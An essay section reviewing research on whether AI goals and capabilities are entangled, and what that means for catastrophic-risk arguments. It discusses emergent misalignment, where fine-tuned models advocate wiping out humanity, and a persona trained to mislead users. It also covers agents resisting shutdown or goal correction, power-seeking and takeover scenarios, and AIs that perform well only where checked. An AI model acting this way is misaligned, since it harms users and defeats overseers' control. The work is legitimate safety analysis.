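### Moving the target inside a network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) looked inside one of the agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. This network, with 3.5 million parameters, had learned to find cheese in mazes where, during training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. In new mazes, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers predicted which with 82.4% accuracy from three distances in the maze, while always guessing the cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time. The network therefore seemed to have at least two goals, and its surroundings affected which one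 it pursued.

"Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" reports that 11 channels about halfway through the network tracked the location of the cheese. Each channel is a grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. Setting a single activation out of 32,768 to a high value often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze. This required no retraining, and the agent could still find its way.

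Their control was only partial. They measured it by the typical probability of each correct step on the direct path to a chosen square, which averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.695 per step, the agent would follow a ten-step path without a mistake only 2.6% of the time, though it might still arrive after detours. Moving the real cheese redirected the agent better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also have been tracking it. The edits worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner, which suggests that the old goal was still influencing the agent.

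The edit had the same effect as moving the cheese and left the agent's goal unchanged. The cheese's location was already an input to the network, like the destination in Wentworth's maze formula. A harder test would be to edit the network so that the agent visited every square.

Language-model agents may represent their targets in a similar way. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines a language model moving through a grid towards a goal. The model's activations contain a rough map of where the agent and the goal are, and its moves are broadly consistent with that map.

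In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) changed the plans of an agent that played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four target squares and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent had no built-in planner, but it had learned to plan by searching forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Its plans improved when the researchers made it wait a few steps before moving.

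To check that these plans guided the agent's behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short solution and a longer one, then edited the agent's activations to make it choose the longer one. The table shows how often the agent chose the longer solution and completed the level when they edited the last of its three layers.

| Change to the plan | Edits based on the agent's plans | Random edits of similar size |
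|---|---|---|
| Walk a longer way round | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Push a box along a longer route | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent remained competent after successful edits, since an edit counted as successful only if the agent went on to solve the puzzle. But its final goal didn't change. The agent also coped with levels that had extra boxes and targets, so its search could handle new targets of the usual kind. A goal that didn't involve target squares would presumably leave the backward half of the search without a starting point.

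### Giving an agent a new reward

In *Searching for Goals*, Thomas Bush, who led the Sokoban study, tried to change an agent's goal. The agent was a network of about 5 million parameters that had learned to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, over a billion steps. Players must survive, fight monsters, gather resources and make tools.

Bush first trained simple classifiers to predict the agent's current goal from its activations, but they did no better than classifiers given the agent's raw observations. Using what the classifiers had learned to edit the activations didn't redirect the agent either.

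Changing the network's weights worked better. Bush trained the agent for another 50 million steps with a different reward, such as one given only for killing cows. He then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying 500 to 50,000 of the 5 million weights made the original agent as good at the new goal as the retrained one.

The extra training took only 5% as many steps as the original training, so the new goal required little training compared with the agent's general ability, as the price reading predicts. But nearly all the new rewards were for things the agent already did on the way to its usual achievements, and the rest were for actions that helped it explore. Bush thought the new weights might only strengthen habits the agent already had. Different goals seemed to depend on different sets of weights, and he found no common place to insert an arbitrary goal.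 He compared the altered agents with retrained ones, not with agents trained from the start to kill cows, so the experiment doesn't measure the capability penalty.

*Reset & Distill* (2024) compared switching tasks with starting from scratch and found a clear loss of competence from switching. Agents trained from scratch with either of two standard learning methods almost perfectly mastered two simulated robot tasks, pushing an object past a wall and closing a window. Agents that had already learned another task did much worse on the pushing task, even with as many training steps. Adding techniques meant to keep networks able to learn didn't close the gap.

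This is strong evidence that a trained agent cannot always relearn, because the earlier training made a simple task harder. But the difficulty was in switching a trained agent to a new goal, since agents that started from scratch had no trouble. The two goals were also equally ordinary, and an agent trained for a strange goal might have just as much trouble switching to an ordinary one.

### Language-model values that shift together

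In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o, training it further on a narrow set of examples of computer code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes advocated wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the result in GPT-4o and tested for it in 12 open models. The effect appeared consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, and tended to be stronger in larger models. If values become more tightly connected as models grow, developers may find it harder to change one value without changing others.

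The timing suggests that a model can learn the narrow skill without changing its values. On average, models had learned 93% of the coding task before their other answers began to deteriorate. A model whose training stopped at that point would have nearly all of the skill and none of the measured misalignment.

Schreiber and Goldstein measured skill at the task they trained, which is little evidence about whether the models became worse at anything else. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that a loss of ability can look like a change of values in evaluations of emergent misalignment. A model may give dangerous advice simply because it is confused. They therefore track eight kinds of bad behaviour separately from capability, coherence and refusals. For 12 of their 13 training sets, they also trained a comparison model on the same prompts with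 good answers. These comparison models showed hardly any misalignment, so the bad answers must have caused the misalignment in the original models.

A model's values can apparently change broadly without much loss of skill. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tests models on eight benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge after several kinds of fine-tuning that cause emergent misalignment. On most benchmarks, these models and the baselines scored within a narrow range. The test was meant to rule out a collapse in ability, so it could have missed a loss of a point or two.

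Training a model to express one ordinary value can also change how it expresses others. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models to express 15 values, one at a time. Training for justice made models express fairness more, and training for creativity made them express innovation more. Training for creativity also made models refuse harmful requests less often, and it reduced refusals more than training for violence or deception did. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, barely changed.

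But training alone often had a weak effect on the values. In one chatbot version of Mistral, it raised the share of responses that expressed the intended value only from 2.8% to 4.5%. The share reached 48.8% when the researchers also told the model to express the value. Stable test scores aren't very informative if the model's values have hardly changed.

Values can also interfere with each other. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) tests two kinds of further training on a model already trained to show compassion. Training it to be helpful lowered its score on a 30-question compassion test from 60.2% to 35.7%, whereas training it to write code raised the score slightly, to 65.2%. The model could therefore learn a new skill without losing its compassion, but lost much of it when it learned another value. The pattern is less clear for models trained by reinforcement learning. On a larger, multilingual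 version of the test, they scored only 15.4% after helpfulness training and 30.3% after coding training.

*Value Entanglement* (2026) finds that in some models, ratings of how moral and how grammatical a sentence is rise and fall together, even after controlling for how unusual the sentence is. This might make it hard to give such a model precisely the values someone wants, but it doesn't imply that the model would be bad at pursuing the values it ended up with.

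A change in values can also make a model perform worse without making it less able. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that warmer models were less reliable and agreed with users too readily. Their scores on MMLU and GSM8K stayed about the same, except that one small model did worse on MMLU. The warm models could still work out the right answer in a test but were less likely to give it in a friendly conversation.

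### Training that lowers test scores

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three small open models a range of personalities and tested three of the personalities on standard benchmarks. One personality was loving, and another was misaligned and tried to mislead people while seeming helpful. The table shows percentage scores for two of the models. ARC Challenge consists of science questions, and WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

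| Model and personality | MMLU | ARC Challenge | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 67.4 | 59.2 | 72.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, loving | 65.3 | 58.4 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, misaligned | 53.9 | 41.9 | 68.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 74.1 | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, loving | 74.4 | 60.5 | 70.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, misaligned | 73.5 | 52.7 | 67.2 |

The misaligned Llama's score on MMLU fell by 13.5 points. Maiya and colleagues suggest that this may simply be because they trained the misaligned models on subtly wrong answers. The model may still be able to answer correctly, so the fall may not be evidence that an unusual goal reduces competence. Scores fell most on tests of factual knowledge, where misleading answers are easiest to give. The misaligned Qwen lost almost nothing on MMLU and did better than the original on WinoGrande. To find out whether the misaligned Llama had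 lost knowledge, researchers could test it in situations where accuracy would serve its goal, or measure how quickly a little further training restored its scores.

How much competence a model loses when its values are changed can depend as much on the method as on the values. *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* (2026) compares several methods across ten basic human values, such as benevolence and achievement. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced average MMLU scores by 2.0 to 2.7 points in three models. Editing selected neurons reduced them by 1.6 points in one model and hardly changed them in the other two. If the new values themselves made the models less competent, we would expect similar losses with both methods.

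*Safety Tax* (2025) reports a more definite loss of skill, finding that safety training makes a reasoning model worse at reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines this "safety tax" as the drop in reasoning performance compared with the same model before safety training, so the tax doesn't measure the capability penalty either.

When safety training weakens a model's reasoning, interference between one round of training and the next is a simpler explanation than entanglement between reasoning skill and a willingness to answer anything. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports, in its survey of earlier work, that training for reasoning can also severely damage safety. The survey also describes a better balance between the two when safety training uses shorter examples of reasoning, and a method that protects the parameters most important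 for reasoning. If choosing different examples reduces the loss of reasoning ability, the training method caused that part of the loss, and the safety goal itself may cause very little.

### Models trained with different values from the start

All these language models had learned their skills before researchers changed their values. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, which is closer to a test of design-time orthogonality. The models' training texts were nearly the same, except that some included invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved well or badly when the stakes were high. Each model then chose between an aligned option and a misaligned one in thousands of scenarios.

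The baseline model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time on the main set of questions. Training on the documents about good behaviour lowered this to 9%, and training on those about bad behaviour raised it to 51%. After all the models had the same further training to turn them into assistants, the baseline averaged 0.49 on seven benchmarks, and the models trained on the documents about good behaviour averaged 0.45 to 0.47, depending on when those documents were added to the training.

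The models with the values that developers want had slightly lower benchmark scores. This may fit Christiano's view that human values are more likely to carry a penalty than the goal of making paperclips. But Tice and colleagues suggest that the mix of texts may have caused the loss. Earlier researchers had carefully tuned the original mix to do well on several of these benchmarks, so adding almost anything to it could lower the scores. Tice and colleagues also trained each model only once because of the expense, so differences of a few points could be partly chance.

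Their comparison of capabilities leaves out the model trained on bad behaviour, which is the one with the less usual values. Including its scores might not have helped much, because further training left it less misaligned than the baseline. This result is some evidence that ordinary training can remove an unwanted goal before an agent becomes capable, as the limit reading predicts, though the goal was weak to begin with.

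### A test that could separate the two readings

None of these experiments trains one network for a very unusual goal and another equally well for a usual one, then measures the gap between them as both become more capable. Craftax would be a convenient place to try this. Researchers could train agents to gather coal, to stand beside water at night, or to keep the number of cows on the screen prime. The last goal is very strange, but a program can check it at every step, so the agent would get frequent feedback. The other agents would need feedback just as often.

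Some agents should train for each goal from the beginning, and others should switch to it after learning to play normally. A third group should switch from one usual goal to another. If that group does as badly as the agents that switched to the strange goal, the poor performance comes from switching rather than from the goal's strangeness. Before comparing the groups, the researchers should check that the agents that switched now pursue the new goal, perhaps by designing levels where it conflicts with the old one, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin.

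The two readings predict different patterns in the amount of training an agent needs. Let *C*<sub>usual</sub>(*p*) be the computation needed to reach a level of performance *p* with a usual goal, and *C*<sub>odd</sub>(*p*) the computation needed with an unusual one. The quantity to watch is

$$\rho(p)=\frac{C_{\text{odd}}(p)}{C_{\text{usual}}(p)}$$

The table gives invented figures for computation under each reading.

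| Performance | Usual goal | Odd goal, price reading | Odd goal, limit reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Medium | 10 | 15 | 60 |
| High | 100 | 150 | 2400 |

In the price column, *ρ* stays at 1.5, so anyone who can train a highly capable agent for a usual goal probably has enough computation to train one for the odd goal. In the limit column, *ρ* rises from 1.5 to 6 and then 24. If that continued, the odd goal would require 96 times as much computation as the usual one at the next level. If *ρ* rose only for the agents that switched goals, the result would support the limit reading only for developers who can't train for the odd goal from the start.

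The hardest part would be measuring performance at different goals on the same scale. Researchers could express each score as a fraction of the best anyone has achieved for that goal, but hardly anyone has tried to keep the number of cows prime, so that record would be easy to match. A fairer comparison might measure something every agent needs whatever its goal, such as surviving the night. That would miss any heuristics needed only for keeping the number of cows prime, so the experiment should report both measures.

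A version for language models could follow Tice and colleagues, using equal numbers of equally good documents about AIs that pursue a usual goal and AIs that pursue a strange but harmless one. Each of their training runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip. Three runs for each of the two goals would take about 120,000 hours at one model size, and the experiment would need several sizes to show whether the gap grows.

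## What each reading implies for catastrophic-risk arguments

Hardly anyone would worry about an AI that wanted a prime number of cows in a video game. Researchers care how much such a goal hinders an agent because the answer might also hold for goals that endanger people. The orthogonality thesis is known mostly for its role in an argument that AI could pose such a danger, and entanglement affects some steps of that argument much more than others.

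### The usual argument in four steps

Writers put the argument in various ways, but it usually runs something like this:

1. People build AIs that are far better than humans at making plans and carrying them out.
2. The final goals of at least one of these AIs differ from what people want.
3. Most final goals give a capable agent reason to gain power and to stop people from interfering.
4. The AI succeeds, and people permanently lose control of their future.

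Building very capable AIs doesn't require any form of orthogonality, since one workable goal would be enough. The claim about differing goals could mean either that the goals may differ or that they probably will. Weak orthogonality is more than enough for the first meaning, because the argument requires only one capable agent with a harmful goal, not an agent for every tractable goal. No form of the thesis supports the second. Strong orthogonality removes one reason for optimism, that harmful goals might be harder to combine with intelligence, but a developer who can choose freely between two goals may still choose the better one.

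The claim about power relies on instrumental convergence, and "most goals" in that claim has to mean most of the goals that capable AIs will actually have. The AI can succeed only if something like strong orthogonality holds, since an AI that lost nearly all its ability by having an odd goal couldn't defeat anybody. Strong orthogonality needn't hold exactly, because an AI with a large capability penalty might still outplan every human. No step of the argument requires runtime orthogonality, though it matters for one of the remedies, changing the goal of an existing AI.

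Yudkowsky's Arbital article treats the thesis as a key premise both in the claim that people can build a nice AI and in the claim that they can try and fail, in which case the AI won't decide to be nice anyway. Weak orthogonality therefore supports optimistic arguments as well as arguments for catastrophic risk. Notes at the end of the article describe two claims about the methods people could feasibly use to build AI. Implementation dependence is the claim that these methods are varied enough to produce both AIs with human values and AIs without them. Pragmatic inevitability is the claim that almost all of them lead to an AI that pursues some particular goal. Someone who accepts weak orthogonality can believe either, and the most extreme version of the limit reading amounts to pragmatic inevitability.

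### From possible to likely

The critic who faulted Armstrong for arguing against too strong an opponent made a broader complaint in the same Effective Altruism Forum essay. The critic thought that people who worry about AI defend the modest claim that high intelligence can go with almost any goal, then rely on the much bolder claim that a harmful AI is likely or nearly certain. The name "orthogonality" encourages this because many readers take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". In a poll by the critic, 14 of 16 people thought the thesis implied hardly any relationship between intelligence and goals. In a reworded version, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. Both polls were tiny, and an early comment may have influenced the second group, but the results suggest that people use the term to mean different things.

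A commenter who agreed borrowed an example from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. People could in principle give cars any goal, but we can infer almost nothing from that about the goals cars will have. The critic also listed ways intelligence and decent goals might go together in practice. For example, developers overwhelmingly want AIs that don't kill everyone, and may find such AIs about as easy to build as any others. An AI might also be unable to model social behaviour well without acquiring some real sense of social responsibility. The critic took no view on how likely any of this is.

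Others think the case for catastrophic risk doesn't need the bold claim. A commenter on Millidge's post wrote that a very weak form of orthogonality is enough to make dangerously unaligned AI the default. A commenter on the critic's essay argued that orthogonality and instrumental convergence together make the case, since a random AI would probably not be aligned. Another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky summarises the argument from orthogonality, convergence and rapid gains in capability, then immediately gives further reasons why the problem might be hard.

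The weak form shows that intelligence alone won't correct a developer's mistake. It doesn't show that mistakes are the default, and the appeal to a random AI doesn't either, because training isn't a random draw. Even if very few of the possible goals are safe, developers could reliably produce an AI with one of them if they knew how. How worried we should be depends on whether they do, and so far they seem to know partly how. The agents that ignored the coin had learned the wrong goal, but a small change to their training levels fixed most of the problem.

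Entanglement could make some goals easier to produce than others. It would then change which goals are likely without changing which are possible.

### If unusual goals only cost more

On the price reading, some goals take more resources to combine with high intelligence, but none are ruled out, so every step of the catastrophic-risk argument remains possible. But hardly anyone would spend extra resources to build an AI whose goal is to make paperclips, and if a goal like that arises by accident, training may remove it because of the extra resources it takes. Catastrophe would therefore be less likely if harmful goals took extra resources.

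The goals that are harder to train into an AI may be the good ones. Training rewards things like passing tests and pleasing the people who rate answers, which makes goals close to these easier to learn. An AI that cared about human welfare even where nobody could measure it might be harder to produce, and careful developers would then have to do extra work that careless developers could skip.

Competition makes this worse. Suppose ten companies each independently have a 95% chance of paying for the safer goal. The chance that all of them pay is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%, and with fifty companies it is about 8%. One company that doesn't pay needn't cause a catastrophe if the others control most of the resources, but it could if AI improves so fast that the first company to skip the safer goal gains a decisive lead.

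The size of the efficiency penalty also matters less in some futures than in others. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky suggested that an AI with human values and 95% cognitive efficiency should have no disadvantage in colonising other galaxies or in an intelligence explosion, where AI rapidly improves itself. He expected not much of a disadvantage even if AI developed slowly. A tenfold penalty would be a much greater disadvantage.

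Some safety properties may reduce an AI's performance very little. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a way to modify nearly any goal so that an AI has no incentive to resist shutdown or proper changes to its goal, without making the AI perform worse. An AI with the modified goal rates its actions by the reward it would predict if it could prevent changes without penalty.

Suppose an agent expects a reward of 10 if its goal stays the same and 4 if developers change it, and blocking the change would reduce its reward by 1. Ordinarily it would block the change, since 9 is better than 4. After the transformation, it gets credit for an unchanged goal either way, so it rates letting the developers proceed at 10 and resisting at 9.

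If the transformation works for very capable AIs, developers could start with an imperfect goal and correct it later. On the price reading, each correction might require some relearning, but people would remain in control while the AI relearned. Developers would still have to work out what the corrected goal should be, and the transformation helps only if all the developers who matter use it.

### If capable agents can have only some goals

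The limit reading is less reassuring than it sounds, because the risk depends on which goals entanglement rules out, not just how many. Suppose there are a hundred equally likely goals for a capable AI, of which 90 are harmful. If entanglement rules out 50 of the harmful ones, 40 of the remaining 50 are harmful, so the risk falls from 90% to 80%. If it instead rules out eight of the ten harmless ones, the risk rises to about 98%.

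If advanced AI can have **only benign goals**, the argument for catastrophe fails at the claim that its goals will differ from ours. The best-known defence of this reading relies on moral realism, the view that some things are worth pursuing whatever anyone thinks. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum reasons that if moral realism is true, an AI millions of times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would discover what is worth pursuing and pursue it. The writer is therefore only about 50% confident in orthogonality. The usual reply is that a paperclip maximiser could know everything about morality and never use that knowledge to decide what to do.

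Entanglement might reduce the risk in a different way, since an AI that learns its heuristics from human writing might absorb human values along with them. That could make benign goals common, but the argument works only if they are unavoidable, at least for any AI able to take control. The restriction would also have to apply early enough, because one that takes hold only when an agent is wise enough to reflect on its goals gives no protection from cruder systems. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* attributes most of the near-term danger to such systems, meaning brittle AIs with access to automated laboratories, hacking tools and money.

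**Power or intelligence as an end.** If every highly capable agent wants power for its own sake, the argument for catastrophe no longer has to show that most goals favour gaining power, and the agents' goals will almost certainly differ from ours. lumpenspace, who expects intelligence itself to be the winning goal, does not promise in the essay that such agents would love humans, and denies in the comments arguing that peaceful coexistence is likely.

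lumpenspace does offer some comfort, which is that a universe without people at its centre needn't be worthless. Human brains may not be the only things that can steer the world towards understanding and beauty. Perhaps so, but an argument about catastrophe usually concerns what happens to people, and they would not be much safer with an AI that wanted to think than with one that wanted paperclips. The practical advantage of this case is predictability. If developers knew in advance that any sufficiently intelligent AI would come to want power, they would know not to build one.

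Intelligence could restrict goals in a way that excludes human values, although people often assume it would leave only sensible goals. Christiano had this possibility in mind when he wrote on Arbital that "most plausible failures of orthogonality are bad news, perhaps very bad news." If capable agents could care only about their own sense data, Yudkowsky's claim that people can build a nice AI would be false, but his claim that they can fail to do so would still be true.

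No amount of alignment research could then produce a highly capable AI that wanted what people want. People would have to use weaker AIs, find ways to control AIs whose goals they didn't share, or stop. Christiano said that he might be more pessimistic than Yudkowsky about the technical problem of controlling AI, and that his optimism came from faith in humanity and the AI community. That faith is a reasonable basis for hope in this case, because the remaining options depend on restraint and cooperation.

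A milder version of this may already be a practical concern. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers AIs that try to perform well only in ways that people can check. Their main near-term danger is that they would handle further AI development badly, since much of what makes it safe is hard to check. Redwood's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that much of the risk of people losing power to such AIs doesn't involve the AI directly taking over the world. The four-step argument doesn't cover this danger, because people could come to rely on work that only looked good even if no AI had tried to gain power.

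Jessica Taylor's view allows for a mixture of these cases, since she expects intelligence to change values without making them all converge. She concludes that nobody can have a large influence on the far future without accepting some of those changes. Wei Dai replied that alignment seemed as important as ever, provided mature superintelligences don't all end up with the same values and only some of those values match ours. He took Land's position to imply that alignment doesn't matter and people should simply push for more intelligence, and he thought Taylor's position was much closer in practice to Yudkowsky's. He also wondered whether she meant that people might have to choose between keeping their present values and having a superintelligence.

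I think Wei Dai is right about the mixed case. Even a small range of possible goals leaves some choice about which goal to steer an AI towards, and steering well may matter more when few of those goals are good. His reply wouldn't apply if every capable AI ended up with the same goal, but the decision whether to build one would then matter even more.

### If most competence serves almost any goal

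If the convergence reply is right, a misaligned AI would succeed more easily, because it would have nearly the same skills as an AI with a good goal. But the reply doesn't show that the AI would use those skills to gain power. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, a superintelligence would threaten people through indifference, not malice, because many dangerous strategies help with the vast majority of final goals. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of this claim, and that none of the claim's leading defences establishes one. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) raises five challenges to attempts to prove that AIs are likely to seek power.

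A sceptic commenting on the essay about sliding from possible to likely observed that the game-playing system AlphaZero uses all the processing power it gets but doesn't look for more. Another reader replied that AlphaZero isn't smart enough for this to be reassuring. Both are right about AlphaZero, which gets no information about computers it could acquire.

Leo Gao, commenting on tailcalled's essay about common subtasks, thinks general AI is dangerous for the same reason it is useful, since the same kind of thinking produces both what people want from it and what they fear. An AI that can run a business can also raise money for its own purposes, and tailcalled notes that a police state would want an AI that could break up rebellious social networks. Gao therefore expects attempts to avoid instrumental convergence to fail, because they would remove what makes the AI useful. He allows that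 less general systems might be surprisingly effective, but wouldn't count on it.

Entanglement would make safe specialist AIs easier to build. If much of competence were goal-specific, developers could build an AI that was brilliant at designing proteins and hopeless at politics. The more competence carries over from one goal to another, the harder it is to build such specialists and the easier it is to install harmful goals in a capable system.

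Erik Jenner accepted that an AI needs some power to do impressive things, but denied that it needs unlimited power. Building nanotechnology, for example, would take laboratories and computers. Killing everyone who might interfere could raise the AI's chance of success further, but people don't need that increase. Suppose a well-equipped laboratory gives a 95% chance of success and control of the whole world gives 99%. An AI that maximises the chance of success has a reason to take over the world for the last four percentage points, which any reasonable customer would willingly give up. Jenner wants researchers to work both on aligning powerful AIs and on getting the same work done by AIs that seek less power.

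tailcalled answered that limiting power is a poor way to look for a solution, because it describes only something to avoid, and something people often want at that. Researchers should work out which kinds of power-seeking are harmful. An AI that lets people correct it might also gather enormous resources and simply never use them against those people. That is possible, but everything would then depend on the AI's restraint. An AI with few resources can have slightly wrong values and still do limited damage, which seems a good reason to keep Jenner's second approach even if the first goes well.

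### Building an AI from instrumental goals alone

Convergence might also be useful for safety. *Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) describes someone who cares only about baking a chocolate cake. The baker doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But if the baker first has to go out for cocoa powder, a melted oven or smashed eggs would ruin the plan. An instrumental goal therefore comes with unstated limits on the damage an agent can do while pursuing it.

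The limits are broader in a restaurant kitchen. A chef who wants the restaurant to prosper doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so it makes sense to waste no ingredients and to leave the eggs where other chefs can find them. All the chefs need clean plates and counter space, and a chef who bakes the cake for the restaurant's sake has a reason to provide them for others rather than hoard them.

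Wentworth and Lorell then ask whether an AI needs a final goal at all. They imagine an agent whose highest goals are of the same kind as the chef's. It would avoid interfering with the subgoals that most agents share, and would try to be predictable and make information about its actions easy to get. They suggest training an AI on varied tasks alongside many copies of itself or other systems, to see whether it learns such goals.

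The plan works only if convergence is strong. When the chef clears the counters to help the other cooks, he or she will throw away a jar of old dough that looks like rubbish, even if one of them needs it. People also value many things that are of little use for anything else, such as a particular stretch of coast. An AI that protected only what most plans require might leave everyone with money, energy and room to work, but still build over that coast. Training could also instil an instrumental goal without its proper limits, as it did in the agents that learned to collect keys they didn't need.

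In the discussion of the proposal, a critic predicted that such an agent would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. A defender answered that it would do so only where this didn't interfere with other plans, and that it would make the batteries available to everyone. The critic came to find the idea useful but still expected strict limits to be either brittle or crippling. Unlike an AI that answers to particular people, this agent might have no one to ask when it is unsure whether an action goes too far.

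### Which goals current training makes cheap

A commenter on Millidge's post pointed out that entanglement makes it easy to align an AI with goals close to its training and hard to align it with distant ones. An AI trained to chat would be easy to align with friendly banter and hard to align with seeking power, while the reverse would be true of an AI trained to win long strategic games. The commenter thought developers were then in a chat phase that made alignment easier, and that alignment would get harder if they moved on to training agents for long-term planning.

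*power seeking agents will likely be developed*, an essay from 2026, predicts that reinforcement learning on long tasks will produce agents with reasons to seek power. This training rewards a model for its effects on the world, and the essay expects the resulting agents to plan for consequences. In pretraining, a language model learns to continue human texts and isn't rewarded for the effects its words have on the world, so it has no reason to gather more computers to continue texts better. The essay also expects competition to be hard to escape, because leading companies will struggle to stop others from building power-seeking agents unless they are prepared to build such agents themselves.

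The risk argument depends partly on how long training tasks last. In an interview published in June 2026, Rohin Shah said that developers were running reinforcement learning on tasks of a week at most. He thought the natural prediction was that models would learn to grab short-term reward rather than form the ambitious long-term goals that make power useful. In response, a commenter cited OpenAI's statement that a model's actions may unfold over hours, days or even weeks, and wondered whether the company was already training on longer tasks. The statement doesn't show that it was, because a model can work for longer than its training tasks lasted.

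The chat half of the prediction has some experimental support. Tice and colleagues made a model choose misaligned options far less often by adding a small share of documents about well-behaved AIs to its training texts. That is an easy way to change behaviour, but the test used short scenarios rather than projects lasting weeks. As for the other half, the goal that current training most easily produces is probably getting good marks on tasks of up to a few days, rather than banter or conquest. This guess fits Redwood Research's concern about AIs that do well only where people check. Redwood also warns that such motives are unstable, and that AIs which start out selfish and unambitious could develop shared long-term aims during use, for instance through the contexts that copies of a model share.

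The table applies the two readings and the convergence reply to each step of the argument.

| Step | Price reading | Limit reading | Convergence reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| People build very capable AIs | No change | Possible only with the goals that remain | No change |
| An AI's goals differ from ours | Possible; more likely if aligned goals are the expensive ones | Ruled out if only benign goals remain; unavoidable if human values are excluded | Possible; both mistakes and corrections need little relearning |
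| Those goals favour gaining power | Depends on the goal | Needs no separate argument if power is the final goal | The skills are there, but their use depends on the goal |
| The AI succeeds | Likelier against people than against rivals without the penalty | Entanglement is little obstacle to an AI with one of the remaining goals | An odd goal is little handicap, even against rivals |
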